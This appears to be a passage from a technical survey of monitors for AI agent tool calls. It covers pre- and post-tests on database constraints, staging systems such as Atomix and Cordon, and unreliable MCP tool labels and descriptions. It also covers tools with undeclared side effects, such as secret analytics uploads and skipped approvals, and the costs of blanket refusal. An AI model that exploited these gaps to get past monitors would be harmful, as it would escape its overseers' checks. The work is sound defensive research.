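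In databases, the choice between checking an update before making it (a pre-test) and checking it afterwards depends partly on the work involved. Martinenghi notes that producing a new state usually takes less work than undoing it, which favours a pre-test if many updates fail. When several computers hold copies of the data, even producing the new state takes a lot of work. Undoing it is then less of a problem, because the database keeps a log for that purpose. A pre-test avoids both steps when it rejects an update.

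A monitor can't use the same test before and after a call. The pre-test for `issue_refund` requires that the order have no refund yet. After the call, the order always has the new refund, so the same query would report a violation every time. The post-test has to look for a refund *other than* the new one. The derivation dropped that condition from the pre-test because the new refund's number was not in use before the call.

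Martinenghi proves that a pre-test is also a valid post-test if the update is idempotent and the pre-test doesn't use the consistency assumption. But a valid post-test may not be a valid pre-test, even if the update is idempotent. A monitor that tests both before and after a call should therefore derive the two tests separately.

### Why undo often fails outside a database

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) begin *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* with an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is 1,600 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid for it even though the trip isn't happening. A post-test on the total detects the violation too late to reverse it.

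The paper describes eight such anomalies in three groups. Those in the first group come from the agent not knowing whether a call took effect, those in the second from the structure of the agent's own work, and those in the third from its contact with others.

| Family | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | duplicated effect | no confirmation arrives, so the agent pays an invoice again |
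| Uncertainty | missing effect | the agent assumes that a payment went through, but it didn't |
| Uncertainty | orphaned compensation | the agent requests a refund of a payment that may never have happened |
| Workflow | residue | a cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket |
| Workflow | premature effect | a job offer goes out before the approval, which is then denied |
| Workflow | contaminated effect | invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels |
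| Interaction | conflicting effects | two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file |
| Interaction | phantom compensation | a supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws |

The uncertainty family shows how tools differ from databases. A database that loses contact during a transaction follows a recovery procedure to find out whether the transaction happened, but a third-party tool may offer no such procedure. After a lost connection, the agent can repeat the call, assume it succeeded, or try to reverse it, and each choice is wrong in some cases. Giving up without reversing the call is also wrong if it went through.

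Trofimov and Novikov conclude that software around an unfamiliar tool can't solve this alone. The tool has to provide a way to find out what happened, such as a status query or a safe way to repeat a call. They identify three other limits. If two irreversible actions conflict, no general method can repair the result, so their order has to be set beforehand. Withdrawing a message doesn't reverse what its reader has already done. And if a task needs irreversible actions from several tools, a failure partway through can leave only some of them done, unless the tools support a joint commitment.

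A tool can make it easier to check before acting. With a price quote for the flight and the hotel, the agent could have added up the cost before buying anything. A temporary reservation lets the agent secure one part while it arranges the other. MCP's standard labels can't express either option. Some tasks allow neither. In a negotiation, for example, the agent can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer.

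### Holding effects back until a commit point

A middle course between predicting an effect and undoing it is to let the agent work but delay the effects that nobody could reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It runs reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately and tries to reverse them if the task fails. If the agent tries to send an email, Atomix holds it and tells the agent only that it is queued. When the task is complete, Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still interfere, then either sends the email or discards it. If another task has changed something the agent read, Atomix aborts the agent's task.

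In one test, a workflow that should have failed tried to send an email 500 times:

| Method | Improper emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reversing completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Each method also delivered all 500 proper emails it was given. Two other methods also sent no improper emails, though each needed more custom code for the email tool. The last row matters for user-defined tools, because Atomix holds back an email only if someone has labelled the tool as irreversible.

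Atomix also deals with outdated decisions. In a simulation, four agents tried to cancel the same order or change its address, pausing between reading the order and writing the change. Locking the order during each call still left about five conflicts per run, because the lock didn't cover the pause. There were no conflicts with Atomix, but about five per run returned when Mohammadi and colleagues removed the rule that aborts a task after an outdated read.

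Atomix's advantage in recovering from ordinary faults is less clear. On 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, with 30% of tool calls failing, agents using Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly. Agents that restored a checkpoint completed 53%, and the difference could be due to chance. Most other methods completed at most 7%.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent edit a private copy of the files and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. At the commit point, before any of these take effect, it checks the whole task against the user's current request, permissions and policy, so a permission withdrawn during the task no longer counts. It can also trace a secret from a log file into a summary and then into a waiting message.

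Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent took the harmful action in every task. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped it in time in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. They designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon addresses, so the result is weak evidence of how often such risks occur in practice. Cordon rolled back local files in about 4 milliseconds, but once a message leaves the outbox, it can only record the message and help with the repair.

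Staging has limits for the shop. If `issue_refund` returns a payment reference that the agent needs for its next step, the agent can't continue while the payment waits. The monitor also can't stage effects it doesn't control. Cordon rejects tools that can't describe their effects, or records them as having crossed its boundary. `sync_records` would be such a tool unless the shop ran it in a sandbox that captured its writes and messages.

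### When a rule was already broken

Simplification assumes that all constraints held before the call. Suppose the shop imported its old records last year, and order 5 has a total of 50 and a refund of 60, which violates C1. The agent now proposes a refund of 40 on order 17. The derived test checks only order 17 and passes, even though C1 is false before and after the call.

Decker and Martinenghi show that such a test can still be useful. They divide a constraint into cases by filling in some of its variables. "No refund on order 17 exceeds its total" is one case of C1, and the same statement about order 5 is another. A test tolerates inconsistency if, whenever it passes, every case that was true before the change is still true afterwards. For every case *φ* and state *s*:

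*φ*(*s*) and the test passes ⇒ *φ*(*s′*)

The refund on order 17 therefore adds no new violation and leaves order 5 no worse than before. This guarantee is weaker than full consistency, but it suits a monitor, which is meant to stop the agent from doing damage.

Some valid simplifications lack this property. Suppose a table must always be empty, and a call would add a row. "Allow the call if the table already has a row" is formally a correct pre-test, because the table is empty in any consistent state, so the test refuses the call. But if the table already has a row, the test allows another.

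Nobody would write that test by hand, but a designer can make a similar mistake by using one constraint to simplify another. Suppose the shop limits both orders and refunds to 1,000. A refund can't exceed its order's total, so the designer may think the refund limit needs no separate test. But if the records already contain an order of 5,000 by mistake, a refund of 3,000 passes the test against the order's total and breaks the refund limit for the first time.

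Decker and Martinenghi confirmed that Nicolas's method tolerates inconsistency, as do variants that don't use one constraint to simplify another. For another method, they could guarantee this tolerance only when there is a single constraint. The tests in the shop's table are safe in this respect. The test for `lower_order_total` uses C3 to simplify C1, but the simplification drops only a condition that would have made the test more lenient. If C3 is already false, the worst result is an unnecessary refusal.

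Tolerant tests don't find old violations, because they never check order 5. The shop should therefore also run all its constraints in full periodically, perhaps every night. Checking a million refunds once a night takes far less computation than checking them before each call. The full check can find errors from old imports, changes that bypassed the monitor, and damage by a tool whose footprint was too narrow. Once someone repairs these, the consistency assumption is true again, at least until the next change from outside.

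The interval between full checks limits how long such a violation can go unnoticed, but the check can't recover a payment or recall an email. It also finds only violations that are visible in the records. If someone enters a total of 500 for an order that cost 50, a refund of 400 satisfies C1 and also passes the nightly check.

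## Can the effects of a user-defined tool be known?

Reducing safety checks requires knowing something about a tool's effects. For a user-defined tool, this knowledge can come from what the tool's author declares, from its code, or from recording what it does when it runs.

### What no program can decide

No program can read a script's code and correctly determine, for every script, whether running it would change the shop's refunds table. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no general procedure can decide a question about what programs do unless the answer is the same for every program.

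Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. For any calculation *P* that doesn't touch the refunds table, someone can write a script that runs *P* and then adds a row to the table. The script changes the table if and only if *P* finishes. A program that could always determine whether a script changes the table could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

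The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular script does. If a script does one simple look-up, reading the code is enough. An analysis program can answer "may change the table" whenever it can't rule out a change. A sound program never wrongly answers "doesn't change the table", so it will sometimes answer "may change the table" for a script that never would.

The shop can partly avoid the question by using permissions to limit what a script can do. If the script's database account has no permission to write to the refunds table, the script can't change the table through that account, whatever its code contains. Such limits are useful only if they are tight, and a script written for convenience may well run with its author's full permissions.

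### What tools declare about themselves

MCP lets a tool's author answer four yes-or-no questions. If the author leaves one blank, the standard assumes the riskier answer.

| Label | Question | Assumed if blank |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | no |
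| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | yes |

Because of these defaults, a missing label only leads to extra checks. A wrong label is more dangerous, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete files with it. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires an agent's software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's reference page for C# programmers, *Class ToolAnnotations*, goes further and tells them never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

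When the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how anyone could use a label they can't trust. One answer is to let an untrusted label add checks but never remove them. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, the monitor can ask the user before running it, and if the label is false, the user has only been asked a needless question. If the server marks the tool as read-only, skipping the check is safe only if the label is true.

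The Model Context Protocol maintainers similarly distinguish hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and is useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract enforces something. If a label is valuable only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from the permission system or the software that runs the tool. By this test, `readOnlyHint` is not enough to exempt reads from safety checks, because that exemption requires a contract.

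A company has more reason to trust labels from its own servers than from a stranger's, but those labels can still be wrong, because an honest colleague may forget something their script does.

Another problem is that MCP treats a change as non-destructive if it only adds something. `send_offer` adds a message and `issue_refund` adds a refund, so an honest author could mark both as non-destructive, although the shop can't take back the message or the money. EffectWorld would put both in its destructive class. A monitor that requires confirmation only for tools with MCP's destructive label could therefore miss the retail agent's most consequential calls.

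Trofimov and Novikov counted how often authors use these labels. In July 2026, they requested the tool lists of all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry, and 4,838 of them returned a total of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one label, largely because a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, all with the full set of labels. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels.

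The destructive label was even less informative. It was set to yes or no on 65.8% of all tools, but most of these were also marked as read-only, which makes the label meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive label that applied, and 3.1% were labeled as destructive. Excluding the largest publisher's tools hardly changes the last two figures.

The census covers only what servers declare about their tools, not what the tools do. It also leaves out servers that users install on their own computers. A script that an employee writes for one shop may have fewer labels than a published tool, because its author isn't writing for strangers.

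Tool authors may also see little benefit in labelling their tools carefully. *When Neither Side Confirms* examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts, the applications and developer kits that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, labelling a tool as destructive had no effect on whether the host asked the user before an ordinary call. Only Codex used the labels to decide whether to ask.

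### How often labels and descriptions are wrong

The same study gives a rough idea of how often a destructive tool is labeled safe. Its researchers calculated what would happen if every host asked the user about every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a host with a destructive tool, the tool would still run without approval, because it was labeled safe and its server didn't ask the user either. When the researchers included destructive tools that their automatic search had missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%.

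Some of these labels may be correct by MCP's definition, because the study counts sending a message as destructive. Human reviewers also found that the study had classified some reversible or harmless actions as destructive. Even so, a monitor that trusted every safe label would probably skip some calls it should check.

A separate problem is that a tool's written description can be wrong. The model reads the description to decide which tool to call, and the monitor's designer may read it to guess the tool's effects. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. In one of its examples, which resembles Bolin's weather tool, the description mentions only a weather query, but the code also saves the city in the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service.

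Their checker collects a tool's code, including the functions it calls within the same project, and gives it to a language model along with the tool's description. It prompts the model to check whether the description and the code agree, and separately whether they conflict. If the two answers contradict each other, a further query decides. In a test on real tools, asking only whether they agree found 47% of the inconsistencies, while asking only whether they conflict found all of them, though 21% of the reported conflicts were false alarms.

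The checker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description, the share was 11.2%. Most of the inconsistencies concern the tool's purpose. In the most common kind, at 35.4%, the description includes something the code can't do, which wastes the agent's time but may do no damage.

Undeclared side effects are more important for a monitor. They were the main problem in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 2.8% of all tools with a description. This category combines undisclosed state changes, leaks of private data and heavy use of computing resources. It may miss some tools that change state, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem. For example, one tool promises to ask the user for approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code places the order immediately. Another offers to convert a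 local PDF file and uploads it to an outside company.

At that rate, a shop that connected 50 tools would on average have one or two with an undeclared side effect. It might find none or several, because about 8% of the servers account for 60% of the inconsistencies.

To test the checker, Shi and colleagues reviewed 200 tools it had flagged as inconsistent and 200 it had not. They found that eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the unflagged tools were inconsistent. In this sample, the checker's precision (the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent) was 96.00%, and its recall (the share of inconsistent tools that it flagged) was 97.46%.

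The checker's recall would be lower for the whole collection, which contains about eight times as many unflagged tools as flagged ones. If 2.5% of the unflagged tools are inconsistent, as in the sample, the checker missed about 380. Its recall would then be about 83%, and about 13% of the tools with a description would be inconsistent. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five errors.

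The study doesn't show how often MCP's labels are wrong, since a tool can have a vague description and correct labels, or the reverse. But the same people write both, and neither is updated automatically when someone changes the code.

### Deriving effects from code

If declarations are unreliable, an alternative is to examine the code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype built at Brown University that does this with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The paper's example is a tool that is described as writing text to a file but also sends usage statistics over the network.

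The analysis follows every path through the code and notes each call to a library function that affects the outside world. For this tool, it finds a function that writes files and one that sends network data. It then produces a synopsis, a short list of the kinds of effect the tool can have. When the agent proposes a call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy. If the user is working on secret code and the policy forbids sending data over the network, the software blocks the call, regardless of the tool's description.

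This method overestimates a tool's effects, as any sound method sometimes must. The file's location is an argument of the call, so the analysis has to treat the tool as able to write to any file. A policy that allows writing only in the project folder would then rule out the tool, even if the agent never wrote anywhere else.

Adam and colleagues solve this with small sandboxes inside the tool. The developer replaces the ordinary file-writing function with a version that checks the file's location against the user's policy just before writing. The policy comes with each call, so it can differ between users and tasks. The developer might forget a sandbox or tamper with the policy, so a second analysis verifies that every effect passes through a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

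The prototype was tested on three coding scenarios, each with a version the user wanted and a harmful one. In the harmful versions, the agent saved a secret key in the wrong folder, used a tool that secretly reported usage statistics, or published a project containing a secret key.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed, out of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
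| One sandbox around all tools, with a fixed policy | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

The results show that the design can work, but not how often, because there were only six cases and its developers chose them. The researchers also supplied a suitable policy for each request. In practice, someone would have to write those policies, or a language model would have to generate them and might get them wrong.

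The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make effects easier to trace. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, for which Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms. The analysis also stops where a tool calls another system, such as a database or a web service. If `sync_records` sends commands to the shop's database, the analysis might show only that the script contacts a database. The monitor selects among the shop's constraints based on which tables the script writes to, so the analysis would have to examine the database commands too.

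If a tool is remote, its server may not be running the code that someone analysed. A complete version of the system would need special hardware on the server to prove that the code is the same.

### Recording what a call changed

The monitor doesn't have to predict a tool's effects if it can use a post-test. It runs the tool on a copy of the records or inside a database transaction, lists what changed, and tests only the rules those changes could break.

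Suppose the shop runs `sync_records` inside a transaction and the database records these changes:

| Recorded change | Constraints to test | What the monitor tests |
|---|---|---|
| the total of order 17 fell from 50 to 30 | C1 | no refund on order 17 exceeds 30 |
| a refund of 20 appeared on order 18 | C1, C2, C3 | order 18 exists, its total is at least 20, and it has no other refund |
| 400 stock levels changed | none | nothing |

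A few look-ups are enough, even if the shop has a million refunds on record. The monitor needs neither a label nor the script's code, because the list of changes is already an exact update with every value filled in. Ceri and Widom's database triggers similarly respond to a change no matter which program made it.

This method is sound only if the list is complete and nothing takes effect outside the transaction before the tests run. If the script also emails customers, the shop has to cut off the script's network access or hold the messages in a queue. A long script can also block other users from changing the same records until its transaction ends.

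The monitor has to record the changes on every call, because one harmless run is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. A script might issue refunds only at the end of the month, or only when it finds a certain kind of error. Test runs can therefore disprove a read-only label but can't prove it correct. Running a script on a copy of the records and then on the real ones is also risky, because the second run may do something different. It is safer to apply the changes recorded on the copy to the real records, provided nobody has changed the affected records in the meantime.

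Recording works poorly with remote services, which are common. About half of the 18,688 servers in the July 2026 registry offered a remote endpoint. When the agent calls a tool on such a server, the monitor receives only the reply and usually can't run the tool inside a transaction. Trofimov and Novikov describe an experimental addition to MCP, called tasks, that lets an agent's software check whether a long call has finished but doesn't provide a way to undo it.

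The monitor could look up records through another tool after the call, but it would find changes only in the records it checked, and those changes would already be final.

What a remote service can access is often the best available guide to its effects. If the shop doesn't give an outside stock service a password for its database, a call to that service can't directly change an order or a refund. The service can still misuse whatever the agent sends it, for example by contacting customers whose addresses the agent included.

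### Tools whose effect depends on the argument

A shell tool runs whatever command the model writes. The command `ls` lists files and `rm` deletes them, so no single effect class fits the tool. The specification's examples include a similar tool, `execute_sql`, which runs any database query. If the author has to give such a tool one label, that label must describe the worst case, so the user gets a warning even when the command only lists files.

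*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposed addition to MCP, would let servers label individual calls. Its example is a tool called `manage_files`, which has to carry the destructive label because it can delete files as well as read them. Under the proposal, the agent's software would send the arguments to the server before making the call. If the call would only read a file, the server would label it read-only.

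This proposal would prevent many needless questions to the user, but it wouldn't make labels more trustworthy, because the answer comes from the same server. It would also add a message before each call that uses it. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the proposal as a draft and leaves open whether labels should be able to change between calls.

A monitor can also classify the arguments itself. How well this works depends on what the arguments can contain. If a file tool has an "action" argument with four possible values, the designer can assign an effect class to each. A database command is harder to classify, but the monitor can usually read its effect from the text. For example, `UPDATE orders SET total = 30 WHERE id = 17` specifies the table, column and row, so the monitor can treat it like a call to `lower_order_total` and test C1 for order 17. However, the command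 may activate a trigger that changes something else, and a query that appears to only read data can call a stored function that writes.

The effects of shell commands are the hardest to know, because a command can start any program, including one the agent has just written. A list of dangerous commands is not enough. LobeHub, one of the 41 hosts in *When Neither Side Confirms*, asks the user about blacklisted shell commands and paths to files with passwords, but it allows an ordinary delete call to a user-added server without asking.

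Adam and colleagues' prototype runs each shell command with a program called `try` instead of interpreting the command. `try` makes all file changes temporary and checks them against the policy when the command ends. Network requests pass through a program that allows only certain domains. This limit is coarse because reading a social media post and publishing one can involve the same domain.

The monitor can combine classifying and recording. It can let through a few simple commands that it classifies as harmless, and run the rest where it can record and undo their changes. The list of harmless commands has to restrict their arguments too, because a command like `find`, which normally searches for files, also has an option to delete them.

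### When the effect stays unknown

Some tools will remain unknown after all of this, such as a proprietary service with no labels. The monitor then has four options:

| Option | Main cost | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| run the tool in a transaction and test every constraint | searching all the records | sent messages, leaked data and broken sequence rules |
| isolate the tool from the network and the real records | losing useful effects along with harmful ones | harmful results that someone later copies out |
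| ask a person | interruptions and delay | whatever the person fails to recognize |
| refuse the call | whatever the tool would have contributed | none from this tool |

A full recheck is practical if the agent rarely uses the tool. For a script that runs once a night, the recheck adds no more work than the nightly check the shop needs anyway.

Isolation suits tools that only need to compute something. For other tools, fixed limits are likely to be too strict or too loose, and in the test by Adam and colleagues they were both. The single sandbox blocked a settings file change that the user had requested, but it let a tool send out usage statistics during work on secret code.

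The burden of asking a person depends on how many harmless tools prompt a question. *When Neither Side Confirms* estimated what would happen if 25 applications asked about every tool not labelled as safe. The share of tool-application pairings in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, but the share in which the user is asked about a harmless tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The figures for harmless tools cover only those that the study's search had first flagged as possibly destructive. All these figures count pairings, not calls, so they don't show how often a user would see a question.

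People approve more carelessly the more questions they get, so most of these extra questions would make the important ones less effective. The person may also know no more than the monitor does. Someone asked to approve `sync_records` sees a name and perhaps some arguments, and can't tell from them whether the script issues refunds. The shop would do better to ask the employee who wrote the script just once which tables it changes and whether it sends messages. The answer could still be wrong, but the shop can enforce it by removing the script's access to everything else.

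Asking for approval also requires a user who is available to answer. When the researchers ran Codex without an interactive user, it refused to call their test tool for deleting notes because nobody could approve the deletion.

Refusal is the safest option for the records, but as a general rule it can make an agent nearly useless. The study also considered a rule that every destructive tool must refuse to run whenever it can't get a person's answer through MCP. No destructive tool would run without approval, but 71.0% of the pairings with applications would end in a refusal, mostly because the application can't pass the question on to the user. Across all 41 hosts, 14.4% of the pairings would end in a refusal even though the user had already approved the call in the host, because the server can't detect that approval.

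Refusing a single unfamiliar script is much less disruptive, and it gives the script's author a reason to describe the script or restrict what it can do. In the example by Adam and colleagues, the developer adds a sandbox to the file-writing tool only after the system refuses a call and returns an error explaining why.
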